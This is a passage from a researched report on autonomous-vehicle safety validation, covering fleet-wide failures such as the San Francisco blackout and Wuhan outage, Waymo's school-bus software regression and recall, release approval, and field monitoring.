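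### People who know that nobody is driving

People outside have less reason to treat a car differently during supervised testing, when someone is behind the wheel, but some do once the driver's seat is empty. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This exploits a safety feature, because if a car stops whenever its system is uncertain, anyone who can cause that uncertainty can stop the car.

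*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandals attacking a Waymo car with a passenger inside, who was helpless and in serious danger, whereas a human driver might have driven off.

Ordinary road users may adapt as well. If pedestrians learn that the cars always yield, more of them may step out in front, making a dangerous scenario more frequent because the cars handled it well. Drivers behind also have to predict what the car will do. The Assembly committee cites research in which 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Unexpected braking probably contributed, though the percentage alone can't establish the cause. Developers can simulate these reactions only after somebody has observed or imagined them.

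### Sensors that wear, get dirty or move

The car itself also changes. Dirt dims a camera's image, a lens gets scratched, and a knock can shift a sensor in its mounting. To combine readings from its sensors, the ADS needs an exact record of where each one points. If a camera is off by one degree, an object 100 metres away appears 1.75 metres to one side of its real position, or about half a lane. At 10 metres the shift is only about 17 centimetres, so a quick check on nearby objects may miss the error.

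Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, assume that engineers can never fully prevent such degradation. They want the car to monitor its own condition and adapt, for instance by slowing down. They cite Zoox, another driverless taxi company, whose "robot monitor" tracks the overall health of the vehicle's hardware and software.

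These self-checks can also go wrong. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. Federal investigators found that tiny rounding errors could cause a diagnostic function to report a mismatch in the vehicle's location when there was none. The ADS shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A more sensitive check will catch more real faults, but each false alarm carries a risk, especially if it shuts down the ADS.

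### When one event stops a whole fleet

So far the failures have been in individual cars. In a correlated failure, many cars fail together from a common cause, and the average failure rate can hide this completely.

In two hypothetical fleets of 800 taxis, each car is stuck 1 per cent of the time. In the first fleet, the cars get stuck independently, so about eight are stuck at any moment, and 25 or more are stuck only about one millionth of the time. In the second, all 800 are stuck at once 1 per cent of the time, and none are stuck the rest of the time. A test of one car would give the same result for both fleets, even though only the second could block traffic across a city.

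Something closer to the second happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sent remote assistance a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

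Traffic signals began to fail around noon, but Waymo told the Commission that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests from the cars began to far exceed their usual volume, and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5.55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which Waymo attributes to ordinary congestion. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve the cars in at least 63 cases. It also says that over 1,500 taxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

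*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of crews at two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

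Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four. Neither count is complete. The city's staff were busy with the emergency, and their records don't separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Cars that have stopped taking new passengers still have to park or drive back through the same dark junctions.

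A fleet can mostly stop even though every car works as designed, if the cars ask for more remote help than operators can give. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has per car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and 20 operators each take a minute per request. The operators can answer 1,200 requests an hour and receive about 800, so few cars wait. In a blackout, each moving car asks five times an hour, so 1,200 answers an hour keep only 240 cars moving. The other 560 stand still, with 20 being helped and 540 waiting, for an average of 27 minutes. A test of one car at a junction with its traffic lights out would miss this delay, because an operator would answer at once.

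On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go self-driving taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, and the police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as their minimal-risk strategy required. Some were on ring roads, where other drivers hit them from behind. Stopping may be the safest response for a single malfunctioning car, but it creates an emergency when a hundred cars do it on main roads.

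By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its remedy, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). It had restarted service in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler traffic. A draft Chinese national standard would require a car to cope using its own systems when communications or remote assistance fail.

### What changed after the outage

Waymo introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, it apologised and described more training for its hotline staff and a system for prioritising urgent problems. But it told the Commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules.

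In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal regulation of remote operations, with backup for catastrophic failures. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. SFMTA objected to the label "long tail" for such events. Any one car will rarely encounter a big power cut or an earthquake, but a city can be confident that one will happen.

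The DMV's rules of April 2026 give companies 30 seconds to respond to a first responder's call. When local officials close off an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The rules also set standards for remote staff. Companies must report cars that get stuck in traffic lanes and state whether several stopped at once, which would reveal a correlated failure. The DMV had published its first draft in 2024, so the outage was not the only reason for the rules.

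The trouble on 4 July came after all this, and marking a region as blacked out does not help cars with flat batteries. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked for statewide standards covering major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* that a local congressman, Kevin Mullin, had introduced a federal bill on how the cars should behave around emergency crews. Faster communication with the operator would help in almost any emergency, while Waymo's technical fix would help mainly in another blackout.

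### How far to trust a simulator

A developer can simulate a blackout, including the queue for remote assistance, but only if someone has thought of it. The results are meaningful only if the simulator is credible, which engineers measure by reproducing real events in it and comparing the outcomes. For example, they can compare a car's stopping distance on a track with its simulated stopping distance, or compare what a detector misses in real and artificial images of the same scene. For the whole system, they can compare failure rates, as Zhao and colleagues did with near misses.

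Agreement between a simulator and track tests applies only to the conditions compared. A car's braking distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is its speed, *μ* the grip of the road and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres per second (34 mph) on a dry road with a grip of 0.7, the car stops in 16.4 metres, and a simulator using the same grip value gives the same distance. If the simulator uses 0.5 for a wet road whose grip is really 0.4, the simulated car stops in 22.9 metres but the real one needs 28.7. The simulated car would then stop before reaching a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, while the real car would hit them. Dry-track comparisons would not reveal this error, however many were run.

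Some developers now use AI to generate the simulated world. Baidu says its model, Apollo World, is training its taxis for deployment around the world (Reuters, *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, 2026). Such a model could produce far more variety than engineers can script. But if it learns from recorded driving, it will probably be least realistic in situations that are rare in the recordings, which are the ones developers most need to simulate.

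Even a perfectly realistic set of scenarios becomes less informative as engineers reuse it. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 scenarios at random and the car fails 50 of them. Engineers fix all 50, and the fixes also prevent half of the failures in scenarios outside the sample. The car now passes all 1,000. The 3/*n* rule would put its failure rate at no more than 0.3 per cent, but the rule no longer applies because the engineers used the same scenarios to choose their fixes. The real rate is 2.5 per cent, so a fresh sample of 1,000 would produce about 25 failures.

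A team that sees only the pass rate, and keeps whichever changes improve it, will gradually fit the car to the test scenarios, even if nobody cheats. Holding some scenarios back from the engineers helps, but those also lose some of their independence each time the team acts on the results. The developer therefore needs a steady supply of new scenarios, preferably from recent driving. The old ones are still useful for checking that faults have not come back.

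### Can the car recognise what it doesn't know?

Developers can answer much of this by pointing out that a car doesn't need to handle every situation if its ODD excludes the ones it can't handle and the car detects when it has encountered one anyway.

Excluding conditions works best when they are easy to forecast. An operator can keep its cars in the depot when heavy rain is due, and the DMV can now order restrictions by weather. These restrictions have to start in time, but in November Waymo paused its service only after cars had become stuck. An ODD also usually describes the surroundings of one car. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark signals, but in the December outage too few people were available to answer the cars' requests for help. An operator could add a fleet-wide condition, such as sending no more cars into an area when the queue for assistance passes a set length. Waymo's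 new alert is a step toward such a condition.

In conditions that nobody excluded, the car needs to detect unfamiliar inputs while it drives. This is hard because the car has no record of what is really there to check its detections against. Herd and Heinemann built a monitor that counts the cones the detector misses in each frame, but it runs in a simulator, which supplies the true position of every cone. On the road, as Schubert and colleagues explain, the car can't directly measure the probability that it has missed a pedestrian. It has to use proxies. One is to run several models on the same image and treat disagreement as a warning. Another is to run one model repeatedly with random parts switched off and check whether the output changes. The car can also take account of darkness, weather and its own speed, which all affect its perception.

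Disagreement between models is a useful signal, but agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because models trained on the same data may all miss the same strange object, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs. The cone detector's 95.66 per cent measures how often it finds the kinds of cone in its test, not how often a car notices that something is unfamiliar, which needs its own test.

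False alarms limit even a good detector of unfamiliar scenes. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar ones. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, then in a million scenes it will catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. If the car stops and asks for help each time, remote assistants will spend 99 per cent of their time on scenes the car could have handled. Raising the threshold for flagging a scene reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar scenes.

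Waymo faced the same trade-off in December. Its cars requested confirmation when they were uncertain, which worked until a blackout made hundreds of them uncertain on the same evening. Waymo then changed the cars to make fewer requests during blackouts, so they now cross more dark junctions without confirmation.

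## How a software update can undo a validated behaviour

Waymo's remedy for blackouts reached its cars as a software update, as most changes to their driving do. An operator can correct a whole fleet this way within days, but an update can also break a behaviour that worked in an earlier release, which engineers call a regression. Waymo had a serious one in autumn 2025, when its cars began to stop for school buses and then drive on while the stop arm was still out. The cause was a new way of predicting what other road users were about to do, which was not specific to school buses.

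### From a code change to the whole fleet

Driving software works roughly as a chain. One part detects objects, the next predicts where they will go, and a third plans the car's own path. A release usually changes several parts. Some changes are edits to ordinary code, which another engineer can read line by line. Others are retrained machine-learning models, and the only practical way to find out how a retrained model differs from the old one is to run both.

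An updated model can make fewer mistakes overall and still fail in scenes that the previous release got right. Suppose the old model misjudged 300 scenes out of 10,000 and the new one misjudges 200. The new model may have corrected 180 of the old mistakes and made 80 new ones. The totals don't show this, so engineers have to compare the two models scene by scene.

Developers check for lost behaviours partly with a regression suite, a stored set of tests that every new version has to pass. The suite covers only the behaviours someone included, and it can miss an intermittent fault even in those. If a fault appears in one school bus encounter in 50, a suite with 30 such encounters has a 55 per cent chance of missing it (0.98³⁰). With 150 encounters, that chance drops to 5 per cent.

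Engineers also replay logged drives, feeding recorded sensor data into the new software to find moments when it would have acted differently from the old version. The traffic in these tests is real, and a large operator has plenty of recordings. But once the new software makes a different choice, the log no longer shows how other vehicles would react, so a simulator has to simulate their reactions. For example, if the recorded car waited and the new version pulls away, the other vehicles in the log carry on as though it had waited.

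Engineers also have to score the replay against traffic rules, because a car that leaves too early without hitting anyone will pass a collision check.

### Who approves a release, and on what evidence

Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company uses to review a candidate release. One compares the predicted rate of collisions per million miles with a human benchmark and with earlier releases. Another tests how well the car avoids collisions that other people start. A third tracks, among other things, how fast engineers are discovering new kinds of scenario that could cause severe injury, a measure similar in spirit to Turing and Good's estimate of the unseen. Some criteria concern the company's own work, such as whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses.

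Engineers turn each road rule into testable requirements and set minimum scores for groups of scenarios. They also estimate how often the new release will break the rules they consider most important. A separate criterion, "impeded progress", sets target rates for improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other vehicles. A change that improves one score may worsen the other. For example, making the car wait less time at buses may reduce delays but cause it to break the law more often.

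Reviewers also receive what Waymo calls a "hillclimbing report", a set of indicators that compare each release with the previous one and show whether a change made the intended improvement. The report may miss regressions, because these are unintended and may appear in behaviours that nobody thought to measure again.

No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues think a fully quantitative total is unachievable at present, and they say that one failing indicator seldom decides whether a release is approved, although single events have blocked deployments. The owner of each test method reports on the release, a steering committee of senior staff drafts a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. The board approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax them for a release that is running late. But the paper doesn't give the targets,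 so an outsider can't tell how badly a release would have to perform to be rejected.

The board also decides how to deploy the release. It can leave out a new condition such as denser fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city whose weather is less certain. It can also install the release in stages, with extra monitoring at first. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described monitoring after deployment as a way to check whether the cars meet the metrics used to approve the release.

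A staged rollout is good at catching common faults but can miss rare ones. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). If 5 per cent of such a fleet ran a new release for a week, those cars would cover about 100,000 miles. A fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles would show up about ten times. A fault that occurs once every million miles would have a 90 per cent chance of not showing up before the release went to the whole fleet.

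When a release turns out badly, the operator can roll the cars back to the previous version. This is usually the fastest remedy, and engineers already know the old version's faults. But a rollback also removes everything the new release improved, possibly including fixes for other hazards, and the old version may never have driven in places that have opened since. The operator can instead issue a hotfix, a small correction outside the normal schedule. A hotfix keeps the improvements, but it is another change to the software, made in a hurry.

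### What the old miles are still worth

Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo's review of each release combines tests of the new version with service data from earlier ones that "remain behaviorally relevant", and that the weight of each can depend on how much has changed. This is sensible, because an adjustment to the turn signals is no reason to discard 100 million miles of experience. But somebody has to decide which behaviours a change can affect, which is hard when the software is a chain of parts and a change to one can affect those after it.

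The planner may behave differently in two releases even if its code is the same, because its input comes from the predictor. When an update changes the predictions, the planner receives combinations of inputs that its earlier tests may never have included, so the developer has in effect created a distribution shift inside the car.

An update therefore weakens some old evidence more than the rest. After a change to prediction, years of data on tyre wear or sensor range remain valid, but data on how the car yields to other vehicles don't, at least until engineers have tested yielding again. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor with slight doubts about a new version has to ask for millions more test miles, but the method doesn't help an assessor who is wrongly certain about it. Engineers are most likely to miss a regression in a behaviour they believed they hadn't changed.

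Releases come too often for engineers to test every behaviour afresh on the road, so simulation has to carry most of the load.

### Changing a product that an authority has approved

In countries that apply the UN vehicle rules, an update can also affect the car's legal approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which came into force in January 2021, covers software updates to road vehicles in general. It makes type approval conditional on an audited "software update management system", the processes by which a manufacturer prepares, checks, records and delivers updates. According to *UNECE R156*, a guide to the regulation by the software company itemis, the manufacturer must be able to prove at any time which version runs on which type of vehicle and whether an update affects the approval. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority.

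Amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026, under a notice from the United Nations (2026). GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposed, non-mandatory guidance on how manufacturers can show that they assess the effect of updates on cars already registered.

These duties make updates traceable, which helps investigators establish what software each car was running when something went wrong. They are less useful against a regression, because the manufacturer makes the first assessment of what an update affects. If it has overlooked a side effect in its own tests, it will probably overlook it in that assessment too. The technical safeguards deal with failed installations. UL, a testing and certification company, explains that a vehicle must be able to return to its previous state when an update fails or is interrupted. That safeguard would not have prevented Waymo's school bus trouble,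 because the release that caused it installed correctly.

For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but a change outside the plan may need one.

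This works best for a narrow product, such as a program that looks for one disease in one kind of scan, where the manufacturer can retrain the model and test it against an agreed threshold. A driving release changes many things at once, and developers can list few of the effects in advance. A regulator could still adopt the testing part by agreeing with the operator on a fixed set of behaviours, including stopping for school buses, that the operator must demonstrate again for every release before using it to carry the public.

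### The release of 20 August 2025

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's own account of the school bus fault. The company had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the fault. Then the driverless release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

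With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, or some other priority vehicle, and should move out of the way. It then drove on past the flashing lights and the extended arm. The fault came from combining a reasonable aim, giving way to buses, with a new prediction method that may well have been better on average.

Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September, nearly four weeks after its date, and most of the fleet already had the fault when the first known event occurred on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its field monitoring, and the police issued no citation.

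The season may have contributed. American schools are closed for most of the summer, so cars road-testing an August release would have met few school buses picking up children. Waymo has not said whether this mattered.

It linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A million-mile road test under the same conditions would have had a 43 per cent chance of producing none. Violations were more frequent than citations, as the first event shows, but a large and careful road test could still easily have missed the fault. Tests that staged many encounters with school buses would have had a much better chance of finding it.

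A different failure happened in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus, halted, and then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of it from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking the car's way and the car could not see the lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. That is a visibility problem, whereas the recall report describes a car that had yielded to the bus and then changed its plan.

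### Eight weeks to a fix

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in how often its cars passed school buses, found the interaction, and wrote a correction. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix instead of waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo validated it, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Cars with the new software no longer prioritise keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

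The last car was updated 56 days after the first known event. Waymo could have acted faster by going back to the software from before 20 August, or by keeping its cars away from school buses during the hours they run. The approval process that Favarò and colleagues describe allows for this kind of restriction, up to partial or complete suspension of the service. The recall report doesn't discuss either option.

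In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin school district counted 19 illegal school bus passes by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. It demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

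Five of the 19 passes took place after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district that updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, with the student still in the road. Waymo's reassurance was premature at best, because the rollout had only begun that day, and some of the five passes may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district's letter doesn't support news reports that dated these passes from 17 November, which would make all five failures of the finished fix.

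On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo to ask whether the company had a fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to file one, and the company did so on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles. All of them had been running the fix for more than three weeks, so the recall required no further work on any car.

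### A bus in Austin on 12 January

The district's count continued to rise, reaching 24 by 20 January 2026, five more than in the November letter, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

The five passes in Austin that winter are too few to show whether the hotfix lowered the rate, but they do show that it didn't end the violations. The period included roughly six weeks of school, excluding the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. The old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about nine passes in that time. Even at that rate, chance alone would give five or fewer about 12 per cent of the time.

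*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), documents one of the later cases in unusual detail. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

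Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on past the extended stop arms and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

The hotfix could not have prevented this. It stops the car from overriding its own decision to wait, but here the car did wait, until a human assistant gave it wrong information. The software had detected a possible school bus, since its question to the assistant mentioned one. The NTSB's account doesn't explain why the assistant answered incorrectly.

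A confirmation step of this kind limits how low the failure rate can go, however good the software becomes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that cars request help in one of every ten encounters with a loading bus, and that assistants give the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. One encounter in 1,000 will then end in an illegal pass even if the software never makes a mistake. Better training might reduce the assistants' error rate. Waymo could also make their errors less dangerous, for example by keeping the car stopped for as long as its own cameras detect an extended arm, whatever the assistant says. Some cars would then wait longer beside buses whose arms had jammed or which the software had misidentified, and the "impeded progress" score would worsen.

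NHTSA had raised this subject 40 days earlier, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December. It asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria that the software or the remote assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked how Waymo changes the assistants' interface.

Ekbatani also reports that Waymo tested its software with the district's buses in December. Staging encounters is a good way to collect many quickly. But the test would have revealed little about the failure on East Oltorf Street unless it included remote assistants who were doing their ordinary work and did not know it was a test.

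The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, after the district had reported 23 such incidents, according to Education Week (2026). The agency is examining the 12 January case together with the others in Austin.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to investigate whether the remedy in recall 25E084 was adequate. NHTSA states that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had updated every car. The query will also look for the causes of those later incidents. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

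The meaning of "a majority after the fix" depends on how long each period was. Waymo's faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the remedy was complete. If NHTSA kept counting until it opened the query, the later period contained about 36 weeks of school. With no improvement, some 80 per cent of the incidents would have fallen in that period, and an even split would mean that the weekly rate had dropped by three-quarters. In that case, a majority after the remedy is compatible with a large improvement, no improvement or a deterioration. If the count stopped much earlier, for example at the end of January, it covered only about seven weeks of school after the remedy, and a majority in that time would mean that the weekly rate had gone up.

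The total would settle some of this, but NHTSA withheld it from its published summary as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The number of stopped school buses that the cars have encountered, which NHTSA requested from Waymo in December 2025, would be even more useful. With it, anyone could calculate how often a car passes a bus per encounter, before and after the update, and allow for the growth of the fleet.

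The strongest available evidence about how much the hotfix could achieve is that Waymo's cars have passed school buses for different reasons. They have done so because the software prioritised moving out of the way, because (by Waymo's account) a car couldn't see the signals, and because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. The hotfix targeted the first cause, although Waymo says the same release contained other improvements around school buses. If the first cause accounted for 60 per cent of the passes, correcting it perfectly would still leave the other 40 per cent.

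In this way, a fix can succeed while the hazard remains. Engineers validate a correction by recreating the fault they have identified and checking that it no longer occurs. The correction for the August fault might pass that test every time, but this wouldn't show that cars now rarely move past a bus while children are crossing, because something else could cause it.

### Waymo's defence

Waymo says that no collision resulted from the behaviour in the recall, and that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians with all its sensors. Both points matter, because a car that moves off too early but brakes for a child is far less dangerous than one that has not seen the child. But the lack of collisions is weak evidence by itself, because the Austin and Atlanta districts recorded only about 30 passes between them. Thirty passes without a collision are consistent, at 95 per cent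 confidence, with a collision in almost one pass in ten. The real figure is probably much lower, judging by the cars' general record with pedestrians.

Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers. Axios reported that Waymo said in December 2025 that the November update had made its cars better than people at handling stopped school buses. Its Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass illegally before it decided on the recall. Human drivers set a low standard here. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was loading. But Waymo has not published the rates behind its comparison, and it made the claim before the January incidents.

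Waymo's best evidence is its more recent statement that it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this statement. Citations are an incomplete measure, since somebody has to record the pass, report it and decide to issue a ticket. The period includes the summer holidays, but it still contains around five months of school. If Austin's cameras and police were still working as they had the previous autumn, violations at the old rate of 1.5 a week would almost certainly have produced some citations. Something has probably improved since the winter, but the cause could just as easily be a later release or a change in remote assistance as the November hotfix.

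NHTSA may close a recall query without further action or press for a new or wider recall, so opening one does not establish that the remedy failed. By early December 2026, the query was still open and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. Meanwhile, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, in part because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). From the outside, this looks much like the school bus fault, because the car stops correctly and then leaves too soon, but the cause may be entirely different.

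## How an operator monitors its fleet

Waymo identified the first known event in its school bus recall through field monitoring, the collection and review of data from cars in service to find unsafe behaviour. Cars in service encounter conditions as often as they actually occur, which no test can guarantee. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened in traffic, so its value depends largely on how quickly the operator notices the failure and how it responds.

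### From the car to the engineers

A driverless taxi continuously records its sensor data and what its software detects, predicts and decides. The full log is too large to send over a mobile network as the car drives, so the car sends short clips when something notable happens and the operator copies the rest later.

In the first hours after a crash, engineers depend heavily on the video clips the car sends. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the boards of both companies, found that the car sent a three-second clip at once and a 14-second clip about three minutes later, neither of which showed the dragging. A 45-second video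 showing the dragging was ready at 2.14 the next morning, but nobody at Cruise received a notification for more than four hours.

People can't review all of a large fleet's driving. At 20 mph, two million miles is 100,000 hours of driving, which would take 2,500 reviewers a 40-hour week to watch. The operator therefore uses triggers, which are conditions that cause software to select part of the driving log for review. Common triggers are hard braking, contact with an object, a request for remote assistance and a breach of a traffic rule.

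Most triggers need a threshold. If engineers set the hard-braking threshold too low, reviewers get too many routine stops at traffic lights, and if they set it too high, reviewers miss stops that nearly caused a crash. When the US regulator, NHTSA, investigated sudden braking by Zoox's cars, Zoox supplied a list of events selected by thresholds that included the rate of deceleration. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) doesn't give the values. NHTSA concluded from the list that the cars had contributed to four collisions. One of the four had not met the criteria for a federal crash report, so someone with only those reports would have missed it.

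*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) sets out a method that BMW has applied to a Level 3 system, and gives an example of a trigger that needs no such threshold. A team works around the clock to review every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly on one stretch of road, the team uses criteria set in advance to decide when to shut the system down there. This is simple and fast, but a car performs such a manoeuvre only when it has detected a problem. The paper also states that BMW's system is performing as expected in the field, but gives no figures.

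Waymo has automated much more of the review with an AI model called the Critic, which searches the logs for breaches of traffic law, unsafe behaviour and uncomfortable braking. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines the millions of miles the fleet drives each week, which frees engineers to work on the most complex cases. Other software then sorts the relevant data into categories for retraining.

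Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the rest of the cycle. Waymo generates better alternatives to the behaviour that the Critic flagged, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix. The new software must then pass the company's release review. Neither account gives the Critic's thresholds or the share of problems it misses. Schubert and colleagues assume that companies such as Waymo and Zoox have defined processes for choosing what their cars measure about their own performance, but know of no company that has published one.

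### Rating an event and finding its cause

Reviewers must then decide how serious an event is, often before they know what happened. Cruise's staff first classified the October collision as "Sev-1", their label for minor collisions, and took an hour and 42 minutes to raise it to the top level. It's safer to rate an event by what it could have led to. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes this approach for problems found in simulation, where Waymo estimates severity conservatively even if the event did little harm. Under this approach, driving past a loading school bus would rate as serious even on an empty street.

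Engineers can replay the recorded scene in simulation and vary it, for example by having a pedestrian step out half a second sooner, making the road wet or running a newer software release. They can also search old logs for similar scenes to get some idea of how often the problem might recur.

Cruise did both, and its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the search and the simulations took about three weeks. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, although the pedestrian was on the ground in front of the car, so the car pulled over instead of staying put. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven only a little over 5 million miles, so waiting for a pattern would have been useless. A single event has to be enough to start an investigation when a fault is this rare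 and severe.

One event can also lead engineers to many others. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox taxi turned right too widely and stopped partly in the oncoming lane. Zoox then searched its field data until 5 December and found 62 unnecessary lane crossings at or near intersections, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). The causes included mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update on 7 November addressed only some of these causes, and Zoox installed another on 19 December, 115 days after the first event. The recalled software had been on the road since 13 March, but Zoox doesn't say whether earlier crossings had gone unnoticed.

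### Who can stop the cars

In Waymo's field safety programme, as the company described it in 2020, engineers are on call at all hours and can restrict part or all of the fleet. A committee of safety, engineering, product, operations and legal staff then decides what to do, and refers the most important matters to the Safety Board. Field reports come from riders, employees, suppliers and the public as well as from the cars.

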